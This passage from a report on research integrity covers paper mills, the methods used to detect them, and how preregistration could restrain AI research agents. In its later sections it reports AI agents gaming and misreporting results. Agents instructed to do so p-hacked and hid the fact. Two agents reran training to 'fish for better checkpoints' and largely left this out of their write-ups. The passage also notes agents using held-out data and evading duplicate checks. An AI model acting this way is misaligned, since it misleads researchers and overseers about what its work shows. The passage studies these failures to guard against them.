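Part of this contrast is expected, since the team chose many of these editors because of their retractions, and a publisher that suspects an editor will check that editor's other articles more closely. But the connections between the editors are difficult to explain innocently. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted. One group, with members in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted. In Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), PLOS said that the problem affects the whole industry,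 and that the researchers used its data partly because it names its editors. The researchers also flagged 53 editors at ten journals owned by another publisher, Hindawi.

### Growth in suspected papers and in corrections

Richardson and colleagues then compared how fast the problem and the response were growing. The last column follows from the doubling times.

| Articles | Doubling time | Growth in six years |
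|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the number of suspected mill papers per retracted paper doubles about every 2.75 years. The volunteers who comment on papers and the journals that retract them are working much faster than before but are still falling behind.

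These figures cover only fraud that someone has noticed. The researchers drew their 32,786 suspected mill papers from other investigators' lists, so some fields and journals are probably under-represented. They acknowledge that large-scale fraud may always have been common and that people only recently started finding it, in which case it has grown more slowly than the table suggests. They also couldn't tell commercial mills from informal groups of researchers who do one another favours.

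A comparison of six subjects within RNA biology helps a little with the first problem. Journals publish corrections for about 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in all six, so readers seem to re-examine each subject about equally often. But retraction rates range from about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to a peak of about 4% for two subjects popular with mills. Ordinary carelessness probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Extra scrutiny might explain some of it, because fraud investigators have paid particular attention to those two subjects.

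### What happened to peer review, retraction and indexing

Peer review failed most visibly at Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley bought in January 2021. Many of the bad papers appeared in special issues run by guest editors. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) describes these editors as either "asleep at the wheel" or perhaps complicit. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that Hindawi's investigators found duplicated text in reviews, reviewers who replied extremely quickly, and a few people who reviewed a great many papers. At these journals, people who wanted a paper published could influence who reviewed it, so adding a third reviewer would not have helped if they had supplied that reviewer too. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), by contrast, keeps quality inspectors out of the work they inspect.

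Retractions started slowly but then reached an unprecedented scale. Hindawi announced 511 in September 2022. In 2023 it retracted more than 8,000 papers, more than Retraction Watch had ever seen in one year from all publishers combined (*Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles*, 2023). The total has since passed 11,000, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers*. A publisher can evidently retract thousands of papers once it investigates them as a group.

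Most suspected mill papers are still in the literature. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted 28.7% of those they could match to a publication database, and they expect the final share to be only about 25% because the number of new papers is growing so fast. One obstacle is the standard of proof, since an email address belonging to a known mill may not be enough to justify a retraction, according to the National Academies slides. By contrast, once the FDA has disqualified a laboratory, it doesn't need to make a separate case against each study.

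Journals can also be penalised. Web of Science and Scopus are databases of journals that their operators consider sound, and many universities give credit only for papers in listed journals. Each database removes ("deindexes") roughly a hundred journals a year, but about ten times as many publish suspected mill papers.

Deindexing correctly targets journals that a broker uses but does little harm to the broker. Scopus later removed 13 of the 39 indexed journals that the broker ARDA was offering in 2020, a rate about 60 times that of its other journals. In May 2021, ARDA dropped a group of recently deindexed journals from its website and later added new ones, a practice that Richardson's team calls "journal hopping". Deindexing also leaves the published papers in some databases and penalises honest authors who published in the same journal.

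Wiley has closed 19 of Hindawi's journals. CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover* reports that Web of Science had already delisted 11 of them, although Wiley described the closures as normal business practice.

Sanctions on authors, such as dismissal by their university, are meant to reduce demand for papers, but they don't seem to deter everyone. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write one, or writing one for someone else. This question is much broader than whether someone has fabricated data, so the figure is not comparable with the 2% to 4% in surveys of individual fraud. The buyer also runs most of the risk, while the mill can move on to the next customer.

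Richardson's team argues that different bodies should detect, investigate and punish fraud, and that none of them should have a stake in the result. A publisher earns money from the papers it would have to retract, and a university may not want to discover that its staff bought papers from paper mills.

### Detecting mills by what their papers share

Mass-produced papers from one source tend to resemble one another, which helps investigators detect them. A picture that appears twice in one paper may be an honest mistake, but the same picture in papers by two unrelated teams is harder to explain innocently, since at least one of the papers must misstate where the picture came from.

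Richardson and colleagues used PubPeer reports to build a network in which two papers are linked if they share an image. The network contained 2,213 papers and 4,188 links, and the largest connected group had 622 papers. Closely linked papers mostly came out at about the same time and from the same few publishers. This is consistent with a mill preparing a batch of papers from one stock of images and placing them where it has a willing editor. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network, despite the strong evidence against them.

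Tortured phrases can also reveal a paper mill's work. These are odd paraphrases of standard terms, which can result when software swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text. *Flagging suspect publications and crowdsourcing post-publication reassessments*, which introduced the idea, cites "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The Problematic Paper Screener, built by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million publications for such phrases every week. Cabanac reports in *Problematic Paper Screener* that it has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions. Its list, *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, has grown to 6,545 phrases, partly through readers' suggestions.

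Scancar and colleagues looked for subtler similarities by training BERT, an older kind of language model that is good at classifying text, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and as many presumably genuine ones. In tests on other papers, the model caught 87% of the mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in one test set and 1% in another.

The team then ran the model on 2.6 million cancer papers, and it flagged 9.9% of them. If one cancer paper in ten came from a mill, about 30% of the flags would be wrong at the higher false-alarm rate, but fewer than 10% at the lower one. The lower rate may be closer to the truth, because the model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s. On the other hand, many genuine papers in the tests came from elite journals or Nordic countries, and ordinary papers may look more like mill papers. Three journals are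 using the model on new submissions. People make the final decisions, and the journals don't tell authors when the model flags their papers, in case mills learn to avoid detection.

Network analysis, such as the tests on PLOS ONE's editors, relies on relationships instead of content, so it works even if every individual paper looks convincing. But few journals publish the names of handling editors in a form that outsiders can download. The researchers could unambiguously identify only 8.8% of PLOS ONE's authors, so they probably missed many connections between authors and editors.

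All of these methods are more useful before publication, when a journal can reject a manuscript without assembling a case for retraction or persuading a reluctant author to cooperate. Retraction Watch's *Journal to retract two articles* includes a report that Wiley combined six detection tools in a trial at more than 270 journals. The tools flagged 10% to 13% of about 10,000 manuscripts a month, and the journals rejected between 600 and 1,000 a month without sending them to reviewers.

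### Formulaic papers from real health data

More recent mass-produced papers often use only real data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview, examination and test data from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. The latest cycle has more than 700 variables, which can be paired in about 245,000 ways. Each pair could become a paper on whether the two variables are associated.

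*Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a single health condition in NHANES. Journals published about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers linked a factor to depression. When the researchers adjusted the p-values as if one team had tested all 28 factors, only 13 of the associations were still significant. Even this adjustment may be too lenient, because nobody knows how many other factors people tested but never reported.

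*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's question in essentially the same population. Six papers in one year, for example, examined the same dietary score and chronic kidney disease. The number of duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. A referee who saw only one of these papers might find nothing wrong with its data or arithmetic, because the repetition is apparent only when the papers are read together.

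Duplicates can make weak findings look well established. Three of the 411 papers linked low vitamin D to depression, but the link disappeared in a more careful analysis that adjusted for diet quality and food security. The three papers had 30 citations in total, compared with 2 for the more careful analysis.

The pattern now extends well beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of papers using each of 36 health databases with a forecast based on 2014 to 2022. For nine databases, the number of papers in 2025 was above the forecast's 95% interval, when chance alone might have produced about one such case. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, up from 7,655 in 2022 and about 11,600 more than forecast. From 2022 to 2025, NHANES papers increased 2.4-fold, and papers using the FDA's database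 of reported drug side effects increased 5.6-fold.

The side-effect papers are the most worrying for regulated science. They rely on a database of voluntary reports, which can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. Large numbers of papers that ignore these limits could scare patients away from a safe drug or make a dangerous one look harmless.

The excess of 11,600 papers is not a count of bad papers, because some databases grew for good reasons, such as new data releases, and Spick's team did not review the papers individually. The team also couldn't distinguish paper mills from unconnected people who were each using a language model to write papers quickly.

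Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering papers that rely only on NHANES without further research. This may have moved some of the problem to other databases. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues report that the number of papers using CDC WONDER, an American public health database, rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. They suggest that stricter rules on other data may explain part of the increase. If so, mills are switching databases much as ARDA switched journals, although Spick's team saw no obvious sign that anyone was abandoning the older databases.

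### Fingerprints that AI removes and adds

Language models have already weakened some of the methods that worked against paper mills. Maupin's team used several models to rewrite published NHANES papers, changing the numbers slightly and telling the models to avoid the original wording. Each fake took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no fake that shared more than 5% of its text, the usual warning level, with any single source, and none contained a tortured phrase. Image generators could also give every paper its own picture, leaving no duplicates to match.

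Scancar's results may show the same change on a larger scale. The number of cancer papers their model flagged grew exponentially until 2022 and then levelled off. Journals may have started keeping more of these papers out, or the database may not yet include all the newest papers. But mills may also have replaced their old templates with language models. A model trained on the old templates would miss the new papers, so the number flagged could level off even if mills were publishing as many as before.

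AI also leaves new traces. The Problematic Paper Screener now searches for chatbot text that authors forgot to delete, and invented references are another clue. Software can easily remove both. Similarities in the research itself should stay detectable for longer. In a random sample of 40 CDC WONDER papers, Maupin's team found the same statistical method, the same software and almost identical limitations sections, although the author lists had no names in common. A language model can reword a limitations section in seconds, but the paper will still address the same question with the same data. Comparing what the papers studied, rather than their wording, revealed the 411 NHANES duplicates.

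### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

A paper mill intends to deceive, and its customers would leave if its papers stopped getting published, so it has a strong reason to hide its records and adapt to each new detector. An AI research agent may have neither motive. The people running it can keep every log and give them to a reviewer, which no mill would do. In this respect agents should be easier to check than mills, provided the people running them want the truth to come out. An agent could still learn to get past a detector without intending to deceive anyone, if its developer trained it on whether its papers passed.

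A paper mill produces only what it can sell, so universities could shrink its market by ending publication quotas. AI research agents don't need customers, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Their output depends on what they cost to run, and the agents in ResearchArena produced papers for about $9 each. Someone who just wants results could order thousands of papers without breaking a rule or bribing an editor.

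Tracing a paper to a mill is good evidence against it, because mills sell fabricated or worthless work. The biggest difference with AI agents is that tracing a paper to one is much weaker evidence. Two papers by GPT-6 Astra may share their style, layout and code even though only one is sound. A detector that rejected both would discard good research and give people a reason to hide that they had used an agent.

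Fingerprints could instead help to trace an error after someone has found it. If an agent's script mishandles missing values in one report, investigators could check all the agent's other reports for the same script. This works only if the agent's owner keeps the code and records which model version produced each report. With a paper mill, investigators have to infer such links from shared images and odd phrases.

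Grouping similar papers could also reduce the work of checking them. Suppose 1,000 submissions fall into 20 groups, each with its own dataset and analysis script. Thoroughly checking three papers from each group would mean 60 checks, and would probably reveal any script that fails in all the papers that use it. It would miss most errors that affect only one paper, such as a misattributed number, so a journal would still need to check other papers at random.

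## Preregistration when an agent can run thousands of analyses

Mass-produced NHANES papers rely on the survey's many variables, but even a single question about one dataset can usually be analysed in many ways. Suppose a statistician wants to know whether the drug in the 13-week rat study slows growth. They could compare final weights or weight gains, keep or exclude a rat whose water bottle leaked, analyse the sexes together or separately, and adjust for starting weight or not. These four choices allow 16 analyses, and a referee would probably accept any of them. Analytic flexibility means having many defensible ways to analyse one dataset, which can lead to different conclusions. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call it the garden of forking paths.

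If the drug has no effect, each analysis still has a 5% chance of a significant result. The chance of at least one such false positive in k independent analyses is

1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 independent analyses, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. Analyses of one dataset are not independent, because they use mostly the same data and so tend to be significant together or not at all. If the test statistics of two analyses have a correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one false positive is about 7%, compared with 9.75% for two independent analyses. Overlap therefore lowers the risk, but someone who tries 100 variations and reports the best will usually still have much more than a 5% chance of a false positive.

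A company testing a drug's safety may prefer to find no harm, and being free to choose which analysis to report makes that easier too. If each of five independent analyses has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it.

Adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired p-value is called p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, whose members often sliced and reanalysed their data until they found significant effects. Journals retracted 18 of the laboratory's papers, and Wansink resigned. P-hacking can also be unintentional. A researcher who sees the results before choosing an analysis may honestly think that the one that gives the expected answer is the most sensible.

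### Why a registered plan restrains people

Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis and analysis plan and depositing them in a registry before the results are known. It works for people mainly because the data do not exist yet. In a drug study on rats, for example, nobody can know before the first dose whether excluding rats with leaking bottles will make the drug look better. The registry also dates the plan, so readers can compare it with the finished paper.

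The effort each analysis requires provides some extra protection. If each one takes half a day to program and interpret, 100 analyses take ten working weeks, and even a dishonest researcher will probably stop long before finishing them.

Good Laboratory Practice requires a signed study plan, which is a private form of preregistration. Clinical trials also have public registries. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries.

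Psychologists adopted preregistration later, after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Reduced p-hacking could explain this, although people who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways.

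### AI analysts with instructions to find support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much an agent's instructions can change its conclusions. They ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, each with one hypothesis. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. In an earlier study of the football data, 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of bias.

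The agents ran on two Claude 4.5 models and two Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, but each agent decided how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. Each agent received one of five instructions. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false and the third described it as true. The fourth told the agent to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend, and the fifth told it to maximise the evidence by any means and not to mention this in the report.

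In the television study, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instruction, which told the agent to p-hack, than under the sceptical one. In the programming study, the gap was 66 points. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was true instead of false made only a modest difference.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full transcript of every run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%. It rejected more than half the runs under the two p-hacking instructions and just over a fifth of the others. Removing the rejected runs reduced the difference in results between instructions but did not eliminate it. An auditor might do worse in ordinary use, because these transcripts may have included the instruction to p-hack, which a dishonest user would leave out. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts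 along with their code and data.

They also found that a detailed plan can narrow the range of estimates agents produce. They gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. They tested only one plan, and a vaguer one might have constrained the agents much less.

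### Opposite results from opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that an agent can reach a biased result without being told to look for one. They gave some agents a short statement of belief, such as that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and gave others the opposite belief. They then told the agents to analyse the data rigorously using their best judgement. The study covered four questions, on immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

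Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, and it could see all its earlier results when choosing the next ten. It then picked one of the 100 results as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

The two groups of agents reached different, often opposite, results on all four questions. For immigration, their average estimates of the change in welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that analysed the same survey, the gap between those with anti- and pro-immigration views was 2.8 points. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years,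 which removed any real relationship.

Because the agents logged every model, the researchers could see how the gap arose. In the first round, the two groups had almost the same average results. The gap widened as each group tried more of the choices that favoured its belief, and widened again when the agents picked their main findings. In one case, two agents got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls. Either response could be reasonable, but an agent that questions only the results that contradict its belief will reach a biased answer.

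GPT-5.4 reviewed the 160 reports and passed 137 (86%). At least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). All the reviewers saw a structured summary of the method instead of the code, and another AI agent had already repaired faults in the statistical tests. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an unaided agent's code is correct.

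The reviewers also often disagreed about which reports were flawed. GPT-5.4 and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40 reports. If the model passed 86% of that sample too, two reviewers who judged independently would agree about 70% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Most of the analyses may have been sound, as Miao and colleagues conclude, or the summaries may have given reviewers too little information to identify the bad ones. Either way, a journal using this kind of review would have published well-presented evidence for both sides.

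The two experiments gave different results on whether belief alone matters much, possibly because Miao's agents had to fit 100 models and choose one, which gave a mild preference many chances to affect the result. Bertran's agents had no such quota. Bertran's team also fixed the quantity to estimate, but that probably isn't the main reason, because Miao's team found similar gaps when it fixed both the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance. A registration that specifies only the outcome and that measure would therefore leave an agent a lot of freedom.

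### The m-value

A p-value takes the chosen analysis as given. Miao and colleagues propose a companion, the m-value, which takes the data as given and describes how unusual the result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have done. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones,

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

The factor of two allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

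The difficulty is finding out what all the other analyses would have shown. The team's method, Agentic Bootstrap, uses agents to produce them:

1. A language model writes several short descriptions of researchers, some with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents work from each description and log every analysis they try, including those they would normally discard.
3. Other agents criticise and repair the analyses, and an independent AI reviewer removes any that still have a major error.
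4. A program counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in whichever direction gives the smaller count, then divides by the total and doubles the answer.

For example, suppose a laboratory reports that a drug increased rats' liver weight, with a Z-statistic of 2.4. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±1.96 are significant. Agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same data, with these results:

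| Z-statistic | Number of analyses |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | 10 |
| −1 to just under 0 | 60 |
| 0 to just under 1 | 84 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 36 |
| 2 to just under 2.4 | 7 |
| 2.4 or more | 3 |

The reported Z of 2.4 looks convincing, with a p-value of about 0.016, but only 3 of the 200 analyses gave a Z that high or higher, so m is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03. A regulator would have good reason to ask why the laboratory chose that analysis. If the laboratory had reported a Z of 1.0 instead, 46 analyses would have been at least as high and m would be 0.46.

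Miao and colleagues applied the method to 897 analyses by the 42 human teams, comparing them with 4,392 agent analyses that had passed review. The agent analyses came from 60 runs that cost about $100 in total. If the human analyses were typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

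The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but other explanations are possible. A fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. The researchers also screened the agents' analyses for major errors but apparently not the human ones, and an error can produce an extreme result without selective reporting.

A low m-value does not show that an analysis is wrong. An expert may know that only one unusual method handles a particular bias, in which case most of the agents' analyses would be flawed. The agents may also all overlook the same problem, although a second set of analyses by GPT-5.4 agents agreed with the first on whether a human result was above or below 0.05 in 93% of cases.

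A high m-value is not much reassurance either. In the immigration data, the middle 95% of the agents' results had Z-values from −5.3 to 2.9. Someone could pick a result of −3 or +2.5, both statistically significant, and neither would have an m-value below 0.05. This range is more useful to a reader than any single m-value because it shows that the data can support opposite conclusions.

### The best of many identical runs

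Agents can also inflate a result without changing the analysis, by reporting the luckiest of many near-identical runs. Two agents did this in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen.

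Both agents struggled before they turned to reruns, and their transcripts show that both recognised that reruns would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Only Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns, and only for some measures. After Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and allowed for Sol's slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none.

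Suppose a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of 10 runs will average about 63.1, and the best of 100 about 65. If someone then repeats the winning setup once, the expected score is 60 again.

Differences this large can easily change which method looks best. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined methods agents use to improve themselves by repeatedly making and testing changes. It found that the margins between methods in published papers were smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method. On one benchmark, the usual way of comparing four methods identified the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

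InnovationEval covers a single task, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this. A registered plan could prevent it with little effort by stating, for example, that the agent will run the final method five times with fresh random seeds and report the average. But someone would have to check that the agent made no other final runs.

### Exploring first and registering afterwards

A registry can prove when someone deposited a plan, but not what they already knew. An agent with access to the data can run 100 analyses, choose the best, write a plan that describes only that one, and register it within an hour. The paper will then follow its plan perfectly. People have always been able to do this with public data, but it took them longer.

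Someone could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeds. If the analyses are independent, 20 registered ones have the same 64% chance of producing at least one false positive as 20 unregistered ones. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that another, OSF, makes every registration public after a delay. An agent could reword its plans to get past the duplicate check, so making every registration public is probably the stronger safeguard.

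Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents requires researchers to disclose what they tried before registering, including how many versions of a prompt they tested and on which models. Researchers can lie about this, but a complete log of runs makes lying harder. Readers can also use the log to choose a significance threshold. If it contains 100 analyses, a p-value threshold of 0.0005 instead of 0.05 keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%, even if the analyses are independent. Someone other than the researcher should keep the log, because otherwise the researcher could delete a failed project and start again with an empty log.

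Withholding the data is a more direct remedy. An independent custodian could release them only after receiving the plan, which would restore the main condition that makes preregistration work for people. The agent would still need data to test its code on, so the custodian could first supply a shuffled copy, like the one Miao's team made, in which any relationship is accidental. Withholding does not help with data that are already public, and removing a published dataset from the internet would not be enough. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings from their training instead of analysing the data they had received.

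Another option is to release only part of the data. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records and gives an agent half of them. The agent can try as many analyses as it likes on that half, then submit one to the hospital, which runs it on the other half. If the agent's discovery was a fluke, it has only a 5% chance of passing this test. If the agent can submit 20 analyses, the chance that at least one fluke passes rises to as much as 64%, so the hospital has to limit the number of submissions. Halving the data also makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large, so the agent will miss more real effects.

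In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which allows more queries. A program compares the agent's result with the result on the reserved data. If the two are close, it returns the agent's figure, so the agent learns almost nothing new. If they differ, it returns the reserved result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. The hospital must keep the reserved records where the agent cannot reach them, since agents sometimes use held-out data during development if they have access.

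Reserved data protect against flukes but not against a biased method, because the same bias will appear in both halves of the data. In the immigration study, analyses that used the total number of immigrants tended to show negative effects, and those that used new arrivals tended to show positive ones. An agent that chose its measure to suit its belief would probably pass a test on reserved data.

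Reporting the whole range of analyses deals with this problem better. Vaccaro suggests preregistering that range as a list of models, prompts and settings to test, with a rule for combining the results. Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

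Thomas and colleagues object that choosing which variations to report is one more choice a researcher can exploit. That is true if the researcher chooses after seeing the results, but much less so if an outsider lists the variations or the researcher registers the list beforehand. The list can still leave out an important alternative, and readers still have to judge whether every analysis on it deserves equal weight.

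### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a different remedy for studies in which a language model produces the data. A researcher might use a model to assess from people's food diaries whether they ate less after a treatment. The diaries already exist and anyone can query the model at any time, so the researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the treatment appears to work. Rerunning the published prompt on the same model may well reproduce the false result.

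Under their protocol, the researcher develops the method on current models, then registers the exact prompts, settings and statistical tests, along with rules for which future models will qualify. These rules must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and may include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the study on it once. Because that model didn't exist at registration, the researcher couldn't have adjusted the prompts to suit it.

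The team tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories, although the second day was no lower on average. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. It counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

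In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model failed on the next (73.9%), as did 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%). The team also followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. Seven hacks had worked on the last model released before that date, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, which came out six days after it.

The diary result depends heavily on a low threshold. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, so many of the "hacks" were probably luck. In the team's published results, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and prompt met the 53% threshold, and 27% of the hacks met it again on the next model. A prompt's earlier success was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would work again. This supports the protocol, because it suggests that registration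 removed nearly all the benefit of searching. But it also means that the 73% failure rate mostly reflects how often any prompt misses the threshold, and a stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives with or without the protocol.

Waiting for a new model without registering first would not work as well, because the researcher could search again on the new model. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one successful hack. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days from a random date to the next qualifying release. The protocol also doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

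This method applies only when the model's output is the data. If an agent is analysing NHANES or a finished rat study, a new model will receive the same numbers as the old one. The nearest equivalent for NHANES would be to register a plan now and test it on the next survey cycle.

### If an experiment costs a dollar

Some researchers think preregistration is pointless for experiments on language models. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment", the benefit is hard to see. On this view, preregistration makes sense for studies that are too expensive to repeat, but anyone who doubts a one-dollar experiment can rerun it.

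Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when analyses are easy to run, because the effort involved used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Researchers who combine existing studies can also reanalyse the literature with little effort, and registration has become widely accepted in their field. Publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the version that worked but does not show which versions the researcher abandoned, and few referees have time to look for them.

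Horton's argument is strongest when a repetition produces fresh data. Rerunning Fable 5's training method would quickly have shown that its score was inflated. The argument is weaker when a repetition reproduces the same bias, as when a researcher has tuned a prompt to one model, and it does not apply to a fixed dataset. Cheap repetition also makes registration less of a burden, because a researcher can explore freely, register the most promising result, and spend another dollar on a fresh test.

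A company can't repeat a 13-week rat study for a dollar, so a plan signed before the first dose still restrains the company. But after the study ends, an agent could search thousands of analyses for one in which a worrying effect on the liver is no longer significant. The regulator can see from the signed plan which analysis the company chose before it had any results. If the company prefers a different analysis, the regulator can ask for the company's full range of analyses, or have its own agents produce a range for about the $100 that Miao's team spent.

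## Checking the people and checking the work

A signed study plan lets a regulator check both the work and the person who signed for it. An inspector can compare the plan with the finished study, and whoever signed the plan must explain any difference. Most quality regimes use both kinds of check, but replacing a technician with an AI agent affects them very differently.

### How safeguards improve research

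A safeguard can work through selection, deterrence, memory or direct detection. Hiring only qualified toxicologists is selection. Initials beside an entry deter carelessness, because the technician may have to answer for it. If a rat's weight looks odd, an inspector can also use the initials to find the technician and ask what he or she remembers. Recalculating the average weight detects an error directly, whoever made it.

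| Safeguard | Main routes with people | What is left with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications and training records | Selection | Tests of the exact version on the exact task |
| Reputation | Selection, deterrence | A track record that covers every copy of one version |
| Conflict-of-interest statements | Selection, by showing whose results need more scrutiny | Disclosure of the instructions and of who wrote them |
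| Signatures | Deterrence, memory | The signature of a responsible human |
| Interviews | Memory | Mostly logs |
| Disqualification | Selection, deterrence | Withdrawal of a version from use |
| Raw data and audit trails | Detection, deterrence | Detection |
| Re-running code | Detection, deterrence | Detection |
| Repeating the experiment | Detection, deterrence | Detection |
| Formal proof | Detection | Detection |

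Laboratories can still select agents as they select people, but they need different evidence. A degree in statistics suggests that someone can also copy a number correctly, because people who can do the harder task can nearly always do the easier one. Agents are less predictable, and one that writes a sophisticated simulation may still report the result of the wrong run. A laboratory therefore has to test an agent on the specific task it cares about. It can test an agent much more extensively than a job applicant, for example by having it analyse 1,000 old studies before relying on it. The result also applies to every copy of that version.

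Disqualification makes more sense for a model than for a laboratory in one respect. When the FDA disqualifies a laboratory, it may presume that all the laboratory's studies are unacceptable, although some of the staff may have worked carefully. Copies of a model are much more alike than colleagues are, so a serious flaw in one of the model's studies is a better reason to doubt its other studies.

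Deterrence is harder to replace. Suppose that without audits, 10 of every 100 studies would contain falsified data. An auditor examines a random 20 of every 100 and catches any falsification in them. If the prospect of an audit stops half of the would-be falsifiers, 5 studies contain false data, the auditor catches 1 on average, and 4 get through. If an agent produces bad data in 10 studies regardless of the audit, the same auditor catches 2 on average and 8 get through, twice as many as before.

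Telling an agent that someone will audit its work might still make it more careful, much as an instruction to double-check may have helped the agent in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. But a laboratory would have to measure that effect for each model, because it can't assume that a model has a career or reputation to protect.

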